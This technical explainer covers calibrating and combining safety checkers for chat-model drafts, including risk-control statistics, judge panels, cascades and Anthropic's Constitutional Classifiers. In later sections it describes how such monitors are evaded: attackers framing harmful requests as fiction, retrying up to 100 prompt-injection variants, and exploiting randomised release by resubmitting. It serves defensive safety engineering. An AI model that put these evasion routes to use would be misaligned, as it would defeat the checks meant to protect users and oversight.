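A threshold that meets a cap on the error rate in one sample can break it in the next, as happened in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's pipeline. Statistical methods known as risk control allow for this by using a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new drafts under a stated limit, either on average or with a stated confidence. They assume that the new drafts resemble the labelled ones. The resulting threshold is usually stricter than one based only on the observed error rates, and rare harms require a lot of labelling.

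### Why an observed miss rate is not a bound

If an operator runs 100 harmful drafts through a pipeline and it releases none, the observed miss rate is zero. But a checker that misses 2% of harmful drafts would produce the same result 13% of the time.

An upper confidence bound is the highest miss rate that is still plausible given the result. With no misses among n harmful drafts, the 95% upper bound is the rate u at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

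(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

A bound of 1% therefore requires 299 harmful drafts, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. With a single miss, the 1% bound requires 473.

Only harmful drafts count towards these totals. At the invented service's prevalence of 1%, annotators would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen drafts to find 299 harmful ones, and about 300,000, or three days of traffic, to find 2,995. Labelling only high-scoring drafts would find harmful examples faster, but it would leave out the low-scoring harmful drafts that the pipeline misses. An operator could collect harmful examples from a public benchmark, but the bound would then apply to the benchmark's kind of harm.

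A checker will pass such a test reliably only if its true miss rate is far below the cap. At t=1 the invented checker's miss rate is exactly 1%, and it would catch all 299 harmful drafts only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%.

### Bounds when the checker misses some drafts

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound for any number of misses. If the pipeline releases k of m harmful drafts, the bound is the miss rate u that solves

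P(Binomial(m, u) ≤ k) = β,

where β is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, such as 5%. In other words, if the true miss rate were u, a result this good or better would have a probability of only β. The method works at any sample size and tends to err on the side of caution.

Suppose the operator of the invented service has a sample of 400 harmful drafts, and the pipeline releases 20 of them at t=2 and 4 at t=1. The sample miss rates are then 5% and 1%, the same as the true rates. Their 95% upper bounds are 7.2% and 2.3%, so an operator who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% has to choose t=1. Moving from t=2 to t=1 raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, and the pipeline withholds another 7,920 harmless drafts a day.

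The sample would have met the cap at t=2 with 12 misses or fewer. Labelling more drafts would not help, because the true miss rate at t=2 equals the cap and only a lucky sample would fall far enough below it. The same 400 drafts do support a looser cap of 8% at t=2, and about 1,600 drafts with the same share of misses would support 6%.

These calculations assume that the drafts are independent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for the actions of AI agents, notes that related items in one session can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 400 harmful drafts were ten variants of each of 40 attacks, and the checker always caught or missed all ten variants of an attack together. The 20 misses would then count as 2 out of 40, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be 15% instead of 7.2%.

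A cap on the overall miss rate also gives little protection against rare kinds of harm. If weapons instructions made up 2% of harmful drafts, the pipeline could release every one of them and still meet a 5% cap. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* deals with a similar problem by giving each type of field in an agent's action its own threshold and error limit, and pooling types that it cannot certify separately. Certifying a 5% cap for each kind of harm at 95% confidence takes at least 59 harmful drafts of that kind, and more if any are missed.

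### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that needs fewer labels but promises less. To cap the miss rate at α, the operator takes these steps:

1. Collect n harmful drafts and score them.
2. For each possible threshold t, count the misses, k(t).
3. Choose the highest t for which (k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. If no threshold qualifies, withhold everything.

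The general formula also covers errors of different sizes. It requires

(n / (n + 1)) × R(t) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(t) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss on one case. For a miss, the loss is 1 if the pipeline releases the harmful draft and 0 if it withholds it, which gives the simpler rule in step 3.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmful draft. The operator doesn't know its score yet, so the method counts it as a miss, which is the worst case. The method assumes that this draft and the n labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely. The new draft is then no more likely than any of the others to be a miss.

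This guarantees that the chance of releasing the next harmful draft is at most α, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The threshold from one particular set can still have a miss rate above α. The table illustrates this for the invented service with 400 harmful drafts. Choosing t=2 under a 4% cap is a mistake because its true miss rate is 5%.

| Rule for accepting a threshold | Most misses allowed under a 5% cap | Most misses allowed under a 4% cap | Chance of wrongly accepting t=2 under a 4% cap |
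|---|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate is within the cap | 20 | 16 | 21% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 15 | 15% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% | 12 | 9 | 0.4% |

Conformal risk control would wrongly choose t=2 for about one calibration set in seven and t=1 for the rest, so the average miss rate would be about 1.6%, well within the cap. An operator who calibrates once and runs the service for a year may care more about the one-in-seven chance than the average.

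The spread is similar on real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits. Some of this variation came from the limited number of test images.

The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The miss rate meets this condition, because lowering t never reduces the number of harmful drafts withheld. The share of released drafts that are harmful may rise as t is lowered, especially if the levels are out of order. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such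 cases.

An operator should also check the denominator of the guaranteed rate. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which actions a phone-operating agent may take alone. It limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out, and suggests a limit of 1%. In the invented service only 1% of drafts are harmful, so a pipeline with no checker would already meet that limit. To cap the miss rate, the operator has to calibrate on harmful drafts only.

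### Learn then Test

For a guarantee about the threshold actually chosen, an operator can use the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, propose. The operator sets a cap, α, and an accepted chance of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold's true error rate is at most α. The method assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same traffic as future cases. It has four steps:

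1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its miss rate is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value, the highest probability of seeing so few misses if that hypothesis were true. For k misses among m harmful drafts, this is P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k).
4. Certify the thresholds with small enough p-values, using a procedure that keeps the chance of certifying any bad threshold below δ. Then choose whichever certified threshold has the fewest false alarms.

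Each test in the fourth step is another chance to certify a bad candidate by mistake. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false certification as 1 − (1 − δ)^N for N independent tests of bad candidates, which is about 19% for four tests at δ = 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, so with four tests a candidate needs a p-value below 1.25% to be certified.

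Fixed-sequence testing avoids this correction, so each test uses the full δ. The operator tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure.

This works because the first mistake can happen only at the first threshold in the sequence whose true miss rate is above the cap. All earlier thresholds are safe to certify, and the procedure reaches later ones only if it certifies this one. If the test of this threshold gives the right answer, the procedure stops without certifying any bad threshold. The chance that the test gives the wrong answer is at most δ, so the chance of any mistake is also at most δ.

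Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 7.5%, and the 400 harmful drafts include 4 misses at t=1, 20 at t=2 and 80 at t=3. The p-values are practically 0, about 0.03 and practically 1. With the Bonferroni correction, only t=1 passes. When the thresholds are tested in a fixed sequence, t=2 also passes and t=3 fails, so the operator can use t=2 and withhold 2% of harmless drafts instead of 10%.

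The operator must choose the order of the tests before seeing the results. If the order started at t=4, the first test would fail and no threshold would be certified. For a release threshold, the tests should run from the lowest t upward, because the miss rate can only rise with t. Learn then Test doesn't require that property, and it can also enforce several limits at once.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to a stream of scores and compares guarantees that hold on average with those that hold with high probability. It recommends a high-probability guarantee when a single violation would do a lot of damage and there are enough labelled examples. Release thresholds for serious harms meet the first condition, so a high-probability guarantee is the better default for them. Conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee on average,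 suits a cap on false alarms better, because exceeding that limit slightly does little damage.

### Randomising at the boundary level

When the score scale is coarse, the miss rate can stay well below the cap even with unlimited data. If the invented service set a 10% cap, any valid method with enough data would choose t=2, where the miss rate is 5%, because at t=3 it jumps to 20%. The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* that the method comes close to the cap assumes there are no such jumps. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect on mathematics problems. When a model stated its confidence in words, its accuracy rose in steps as the target accuracy rose. Risk control still worked, but accuracy followed the target more closely with a finer confidence signal.

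An operator can close the gap by releasing a random share, q, of the drafts at the boundary level. If the invented pipeline releases levels 1 and 2 and a share q of level 3, its error rates are

miss rate = 5% + q × 15%,
false-alarm rate = 2% − q × 1.5%.

With q = 1/3, the miss rate is exactly 10% and the false-alarm rate falls to 1.5%. The pipeline withholds 495 fewer harmless drafts a day than at t = 2 and releases 50 more harmful ones. Conformal risk control can also choose q, by counting each harmful draft at level 3 as a loss of q. If 60 of the 400 harmful calibration drafts are at level 3 and 20 are below it, the rule (20 + 60q + 1) / 401 ≤ 0.10 allows q up to about 0.32.

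*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that when many cases share the same score, a random rule at the threshold can outperform every fixed rule on some performance measures. Randomising cannot, however, reduce total expected cost below that of the best fixed rule. For given costs of harms and refusals, the expected total changes linearly with q, the probability of releasing a case at the threshold score. Releasing all or none of those cases is therefore at least as good as any mixture, and randomising helps only an operator who has to meet a cap.

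The main objection to random release is that it treats like drafts differently. Two users whose drafts both score 3 may get different results, and the operator can't give either of them a reason. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) includes a formal fairness definition that reflects this concern. It requires any two cases within a set distance of each other to have nearly the same probability of a positive decision. Random release meets this requirement for drafts at the same level, since each has the same probability q of release. But users experience the decision, not the probability, so meeting the requirement does not fully answer the objection.

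Random release also lets users retry until a draft gets through. If a third of level 3 drafts are released, a user who tries five times has an 87% chance of at least one release. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) acknowledge that randomness can make stochastic classifiers hard to use, and study how closely a fixed rule can imitate them. For example, an operator could calculate a number from the draft's text and release the draft if the number falls in a chosen range. Identical drafts would then get the same decision, but changing one word could reverse it.

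If the judge's interface returns token probabilities, dividing the drafts within a level by probability-weighted score is better than dividing them at random, because the score separates them by estimated risk. Random release makes more sense as a temporary measure when the checker returns only a level and the next stricter threshold would block too much.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses randomness differently, to make the calibrated threshold vary less from one sample to the next. The method divides the calibration set into batches and gives random weights to the cases in each batch, which removes ties in the estimated error rates. This adds no new cut-offs on a five-level scale. With G batches, the correction also becomes 1 / (G + 1), which can be large. With 400 drafts in 20 batches, the correction alone would take up 4.8 percentage points of a 5% cap.

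### When no threshold can be certified

Sometimes a target cannot be met, however good the statistics are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied six open-weight models that extracted names from text, produced structured data, answered questions and classified items. The system released only answers with a high enough reliability score. The aim was 90% confidence that the error rate among released answers was below a target.

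Let μ be the error rate if the system releases everything, and α the target. Suppose the system releases a share p of its answers. At best, those answers have an error rate of α and every withheld answer is wrong, so

μ ≤ α × p + 1 × (1 − p).

Rearranging this shows that the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. One model made errors at a rate of 24% when it extracted names from news text. To reach 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even with a perfect reliability score. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% would have to withhold at least 35.6%. If no single answer can have a loss above some maximum M below 1, the inequality becomes μ ≤ α × p + M × (1 − p), and the minimum share rises to (μ − α) / (M − α).

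Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The simplest statistical test certified 51 of them, a test that accounts for how much the errors vary certified 72, and a test based on a betting game certified 80. Of those 80, 72 came from the 88 combinations where errors varied least. In the main split, no certified combination exceeded its target on the test data. Over five splits, the betting test certified 409 combinations in total, and one of them exceeded its target.

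The choice of test matters because some tests have wide safety margins. The simplest one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

to the observed error rate, where n is the number of released answers in the calibration set. With δ = 0.1 and 400 answers, that is 6.1 percentage points, so the test could not certify a 5% target even if every answer were correct. Clopper–Pearson would give an upper bound of 0.6% for the same perfect record. It needs errors that are simply present or absent, though, and some of the tasks gave partial credit.

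For a chat service with rare harms, the minimum share of drafts to withhold is usually small. To reduce the harmful share of released drafts from 1% to 0.1%, the invented service must withhold at least 0.9% of its drafts. Because its checker is imperfect, it has to use t=2 and withhold 2.9%. This minimum is much higher for a system whose outputs are often wrong, and there a better generator helps more than a better threshold because it lowers μ.

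A cap on the miss rate has no such minimum, since a service can always meet it by withholding everything. The operator's limits there are the number of harmless drafts it must withhold and the number of harmful examples available.

### Fixed and calibrated judge thresholds

Pang and colleagues compared fixed and calibrated thresholds for a judge that scored answers to factual questions from 0 to 100. With fixed thresholds, the system released answers that scored above a set value, from 80 to 99. With calibrated thresholds, it used conformal risk control to choose the value for the same judge's scores. The researchers measured factual error as each answer's distance from the reference answers, and reported how much lower it was among released answers than among withheld ones.

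| Error limit, α | Reduction with a fixed threshold | Reduction with a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.10 | 8.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.15 | 9.1% | 55.0% |
| 0.20 | 9.0% | 46.5% |

The results suggest that a round threshold such as 80 out of 100 can be a poor guess. But they do not include how many answers each setting released, so much of the calibrated system's improvement may have come from withholding far more answers. In a fair comparison, both settings would release the same share of answers.

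Replacing the judge's score gave a larger reduction than calibrating it at the looser limits. At α = 0.20, scoring each answer by how closely it agreed with other answers to the same question gave a reduction of 86.0%, compared with 46.5% for the calibrated judge. The number of released answers is again missing, which weakens this comparison too.

### Certifying a judge's prompt

Some checkers return only "block" or "allow", or a severity level that is too coarse, so the operator has no suitable threshold to choose. If the checker is a language-model judge, the operator can change its prompt instead. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to find a prompt that allows as much harmless content as possible while keeping the miss rate under a cap.

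The first, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), applies Learn then Test to a list of prompts:

1. An automatic prompt writer produces 20 prompts from training data.
2. The judge runs with each prompt on a separate set of labelled examples.
3. For each prompt, the operator calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate, with the accepted chance of failure divided by 20.
4. Among the prompts whose bounds are within the cap, the operator picks the one that passes the most harmless examples.

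Prompts have no natural order from strict to lenient, so CPS uses the Bonferroni correction. With a small sample, this means a prompt's observed miss rate must be well below the cap. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) to meet a 10% cap with 90% confidence overall.

The second method, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless examples and a promising uncertified one to catch more attacks. The model's examples all come from the training data, but each certification result reveals something about the certification set. After enough rounds, the prompts could fit that set's peculiarities rather than harmful content in general.

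CRISP limits this leakage by checking each prompt on the training data first. If the upper bound from the training data is above the cap, it rejects the prompt without using the certification set. Otherwise, it calculates a second bound from the certification set. If the training bound is higher, the search receives only that bound. If not, the search receives a rounded figure, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

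Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. Two contained prompt injections, and two contained responses that leaked a confidential system prompt or private information. They tested each injection dataset with two judges and three caps (10%, 20% and 30%), which made 12 settings. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12, and CPS in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on test data, including those for the leak datasets, where the cap was 30%.

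With GPT-4o mini as the judge, tightening the cap from 30% to 10% raised the share of harmless texts that CRISP's prompt wrongly blocked from 14% to 42% on one injection dataset. Even a 10% cap is loose when a miss could cause serious harm. CRISP's prompts also did not always outperform those from ordinary prompt optimisers, which ignore the cap. On leaked system prompts, CRISP's choice missed 8% of leaks and blocked 40% of harmless responses, while an ordinary optimiser's prompt missed 6% and blocked 35%, so CRISP's only advantage there was its guarantee.

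The researchers also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of one injection dataset. It certified a prompt in 49 splits when the miss rate was capped at 20%, and in all 50 when the cap was 30%. On the test data, none of these prompts exceeded its cap, and the miss rates averaged only 9% and 15%, so the method was stricter than it needed to be.

An operator whose judge returns a five-level score could choose the prompt and the threshold together. With 20 prompts, they would assign δ/20 to each prompt and test its thresholds from strictest to most lenient. This would give each prompt as many as three more usable operating points without further correction.

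### When future drafts differ

Every method here assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Conformal risk control, including the version by Pang and colleagues, requires exchangeability. Clopper–Pearson bounds, Learn then Test, Kotte's tests, CPS and CRISP require independent draws from the same traffic. None of them requires assumptions about what that traffic looks like or how good the checker is, so they work with any score. But new users, a new generator or an updated judge can invalidate the guarantee. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 exceeded their targets.

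The labels must also be correct. If annotators overlook a kind of harm, the calibration set contains no examples of it, and the bound does not cover it.

Attackers who adapt deliberately break the assumption. At t=1, the invented service releases 10 of its 1,000 harmful drafts a day. Suppose attackers work out that all ten presented the harmful content as fiction, and send another 990 requests that produce drafts of the same kind. The pipeline would then release 1,000 of 1,990 harmful drafts, a miss rate of 50%, with the same checker and threshold. The 1% figure was correct for the earlier traffic, but attackers chose the new requests to produce drafts that the checker misses. A larger calibration set from the earlier traffic would not have prevented this.

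Jawad and colleagues tested a simple attack of this kind. The attacker sends up to 100 altered versions of the same injection and succeeds if the judge allows any of them. The attacker succeeded with 80% of injections against the prompts from two ordinary optimisers, after 40 versions for one optimiser's prompt and 100 for the other's. The attacker succeeded with at most 7% against CRISP's prompt with the 10% cap.

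The result is encouraging, but only 30 injections were tested, and two successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20%. The same prompt also blocked 42% of harmless texts, so much of its resistance may come from being strict. The researchers say their guarantee does not cover such attacks, and an attacker who learned from each refusal could do better than one who tried prepared variants.

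## Combining several scores

Many pipelines produce several risk scores per draft, either because they run several checkers or because one checker scores several kinds of harm. The operator then needs a rule for turning those scores into a single decision. An extra checker can catch harmful drafts that the others miss, but it can also add false alarms, and it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the others.

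### Voting rules

Suppose each checker flags a draft when the checker's score is above its threshold. A pipeline can withhold the draft if any checker flags it, only if all of them do, or if at least m of the n checkers do. Under the any-flag rule, a harmful draft gets through only if every checker misses it, but one false flag is enough to withhold a harmless draft. Requiring all the checkers to flag the draft has the opposite effects, and the other m-of-n rules lie in between.

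Take two checkers that each have the invented checker's error rates at t=2, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If they err independently, both miss the same harmful draft 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. For misses that are correlated, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)),

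where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss about 2.6% of harmful drafts, ten times the independent figure. The same formula works for false alarms.

| Withhold the draft if | Miss rate, independent | False-alarm rate, independent | Miss rate, ρ = 0.5 | False-alarm rate, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker objects (no second checker) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
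| Either of two objects | 0.25% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Both of two object | 9.8% | 0.04% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| At least two of three object | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.6–7.4% | 1.0–3.0% |

The last row has ranges because the correlation between each pair of checkers does not determine how often all three err together.

If a released harm counts as 100 units of loss and a wrongful refusal as 1, the invented service loses 6,980 units a day with a single checker. Adding a second checker under the either-objects rule lowers this to 4,170 if the two are independent and to 5,575 if ρ is 0.5 for both kinds of error, so the correlation halves the reduction. Requiring both to object raises the loss to at least 8,385, because with these weights the extra misses outweigh the wrongful refusals it avoids.

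False alarms accumulate as the operator adds checkers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that, under the any-objects rule, the combined false-alarm rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. Ten independent checkers at 2% each would withhold 18% of harmless drafts. To guarantee a combined rate of 2% whatever the correlation, the operator would have to hold each of the ten to 0.2%, and the more lenient thresholds this requires would make each checker miss more. The study combined up to three classifiers to detect changes in traffic. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding the third detected no more. The researchers did not adjust the thresholds as they added classifiers, so some of the pair's gain may have come with more false alarms.

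Relaxing both thresholds gives a fairer test of a second checker. At t=3, each invented checker misses 20% of harmful drafts and withholds 0.5% of harmless ones. Under the either-objects rule, two independent checkers at t=3 have a miss rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, both lower than for one checker at t=2. With ρ = 0.5, the miss rate rises to 12% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, and the pair is no longer clearly better than the single checker.

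### Worst levels and average log-odds

If all checkers share one threshold, acting on the highest level that any of them gives is the same as the any-objects rule. Acting on the lowest level is the same as requiring all of them to object, and acting on the median of three is the same as requiring two of the three to object. These rules need no assumption about the distance between levels, but they treat a 3 from one checker as equally serious as a 3 from another. Unless the operator calibrates the scores first, a harsh checker will decide most cases when the highest level is used.

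Averaging uses more of the information in the scores. The operator converts each calibrated probability to log-odds and takes a weighted average. Suppose one checker gives a draft a 3 and another gives it a 4. If both are calibrated like the invented checker, the probabilities are 9.2% and 43%. With equal weights, the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 22%.

That figure is too low if the two checkers' scores are independent within each group, harmful and harmless. Level 3 is 10 times as common among harmful drafts as among harmless ones, and level 4 is 75 times as common, so the pair would be 750 times as common. The odds that a draft is harmful start at 1 to 99, so the pair would raise them to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. With real checkers, the probability depends on how much their evidence overlaps. An average can rank drafts well without being a correct probability, so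 an operator who plans to use a cost-based threshold should recalibrate the combined score.

### How often checkers make the same mistakes

Two recent studies measured the overlap for panels of language-model judges. Both summarise it as an effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel can be worth more than two independent judges. The figure describes how much information the votes contain, and does not directly predict a panel's accuracy.

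Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave the weighting methods the correct answers.

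The comparison favors the single judge a little, because Kohli picked the best one after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was best on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. An operator with no labelled drafts wouldn't know which to choose, and a panel avoids relying on the worst judge alone. With a few hundred labels, an operator can usually do better by finding one good judge than by adding more judges.

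Judges from different companies can still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and helpfulness of answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual judges averaged 71%. The study measured errors in comparing responses, not misses on a risk score, but its results suggest that 0.5 is a realistic correlation for two leading judges.

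Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap in their errors. On RewardBench, the error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one averaged only 0.07. But adding judges that make different mistakes helps only if they are accurate enough. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the open-weight judges were nearly as accurate as the frontier ones, adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. On RewardBench they were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's 91.5% fell short of the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own.

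Underestimating the correlation between scores can lead a team to release more flawed items than it expects. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculated how many automated tests a new AI model should have to pass before release. In one example, a team has 490 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, and releases only those that pass all 12 tests. The team should expect to release 0.4 flawed candidates if the tests have a correlation of 0.2, and 4.3 if the correlation is 0.4. These figures don't apply directly to a chat service's drafts, because Pollanen's correlation is between underlying scores rather than pass-or-fail results, and a far larger share of the candidates are flawed.

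An operator can avoid estimating the correlation between checkers by running them all on the same labelled harmful drafts, applying the combined rule and counting how many drafts it releases. A Clopper–Pearson bound on the release rate, calculated from that count, already reflects any overlap in what the checkers miss.

### What a full stack of safeguards costs

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. The stack included a guard model, filters, probes and a system prompt that encourages refusal. Under an automated attack that adapted to each defence, the guard alone let through 3% of harmful requests and the whole stack 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 57%, compared with 65%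 for the best of the six alone and an estimate of 47% from combining their separate results. The guard's miss rate also depended on the attack, rising to 19% under a second kind.

The extra layers led to many more refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the guard alone led to refusals of 26% and the full stack to refusals of 83%. Without interactions between the safeguards, the stack would have refused only the 60 prompts that at least one of them refused when used alone. It refused 23 more because two of the safeguards change how the model writes its answer, and the combination produced refusals that no single safeguard did. Checkers that only score a finished draft cannot interact in this way, so 60%, which is still more than twice the guard's own rate, is the better guide for them.

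### Several votes on one draft

An operator can also form a panel by asking one model the same question several times. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had n copies of a language model vote on a draft. The pipeline released the draft if at least k copies approved it, and otherwise asked the generator for a new one. If each copy approves a bad draft with probability a, the chance that the panel approves it is

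P(release) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. The same formula with the approval rate for good drafts gives the chance that a good draft passes. Together with the share of drafts that are bad, the two results predict the share of released drafts that are bad.

The researchers tested this on two tasks with six votes per draft. In one, GPT-4o mini had to stick to the right answer to a maths problem when the user insisted on a wrong one. It failed 62% of the time without checks, and 15.6% of the answers that passed the panel were wrong, very close to the predicted 15.5%. In the other, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret. It revealed the password in 22% of drafts without checks and in 3.2% of released drafts, compared with a predicted 2.2%.

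The paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but its predictions match its formula only if three approvals are enough. With four, the formula would give about 3.7% and 0.4%. The share of drafts that passed in the maths task also fits a threshold of three, so anyone who copies the settings should recalculate them.

The formula tends to overstate safety because it assumes all bad drafts are equally easy to spot. Suppose bad drafts receive approval on 20% of votes on average, and release takes four approvals out of six. If every bad draft has a 20% approval rate, the panel releases 1.7% of them. If a fifth of bad drafts are approved on every vote and the rest on none, it releases 20%, however many votes are added. Watts and Sokol's second method gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. It predicted 17.2% and 4.2%, slightly above the measured failure rates in both tasks. Each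 task used a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence about a service whose harmful drafts vary widely.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap checker reads every draft and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive checker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object-detection system whose early stage rejected most negative examples with little computation. In the simplest version, the pipeline withholds a draft only if both checkers object. This is an all-object rule that saves money because most drafts skip the expensive check.

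Suppose the cheap checker has the invented checker's error rates at t=1, and the expensive one has those at t=2. The cheap checker escalates 10,890 of the day's 100,000 drafts, including 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so the cascade avoids 89% of the expensive checks. The cheap checker flags 10% of harmless drafts, but the cascade withholds at most 2% of them because the expensive checker makes the final decision on every escalated draft. The expensive checker alone would miss 5% of harmful drafts, and the cascade misses between 5% and 6%, depending on whether the two checkers miss the same drafts.

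A checker that escalates drafts can be far more sensitive than one that refuses them, because its false alarms only add computing time and some delay. Its misses are final, since the expensive checker never sees those drafts. The operator should therefore set its threshold to catch nearly everything harmful, then check whether there is enough capacity to examine the drafts it escalates. Shared misses weaken the any-objects rule but do no extra damage in a cascade. The cascade still depends on its final stage. In Lan and colleagues' prompt-injection system, GPT-5.5 flagged almost every harmless input it reviewed, so escalation prevented few mistaken refusals.

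### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a cascade in use. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) on topics such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

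Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Either could block an exchange. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a week-long public demonstration, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question.

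Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the system's two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input. This made attacks harder but increased compute use by half, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it.

In this cascade, the smaller classifier's threshold was set to limit misses, so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. The larger classifier's threshold was set to limit false alarms, so that when used alone it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger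 classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the next reduction had to come from screening all the traffic with less compute.

The production system screens with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. This costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

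z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a logit. The probe therefore still counts after it has escalated an exchange. Suppose the classifier's logit is −1, a probability of 27%. If the probe's logit is 4, the final logit is 1.75, or 85%. If the probe's logit is 1, the final logit is 0.1, or 52%. In a simple cascade the classifier alone would decide, and both exchanges would get the same result.

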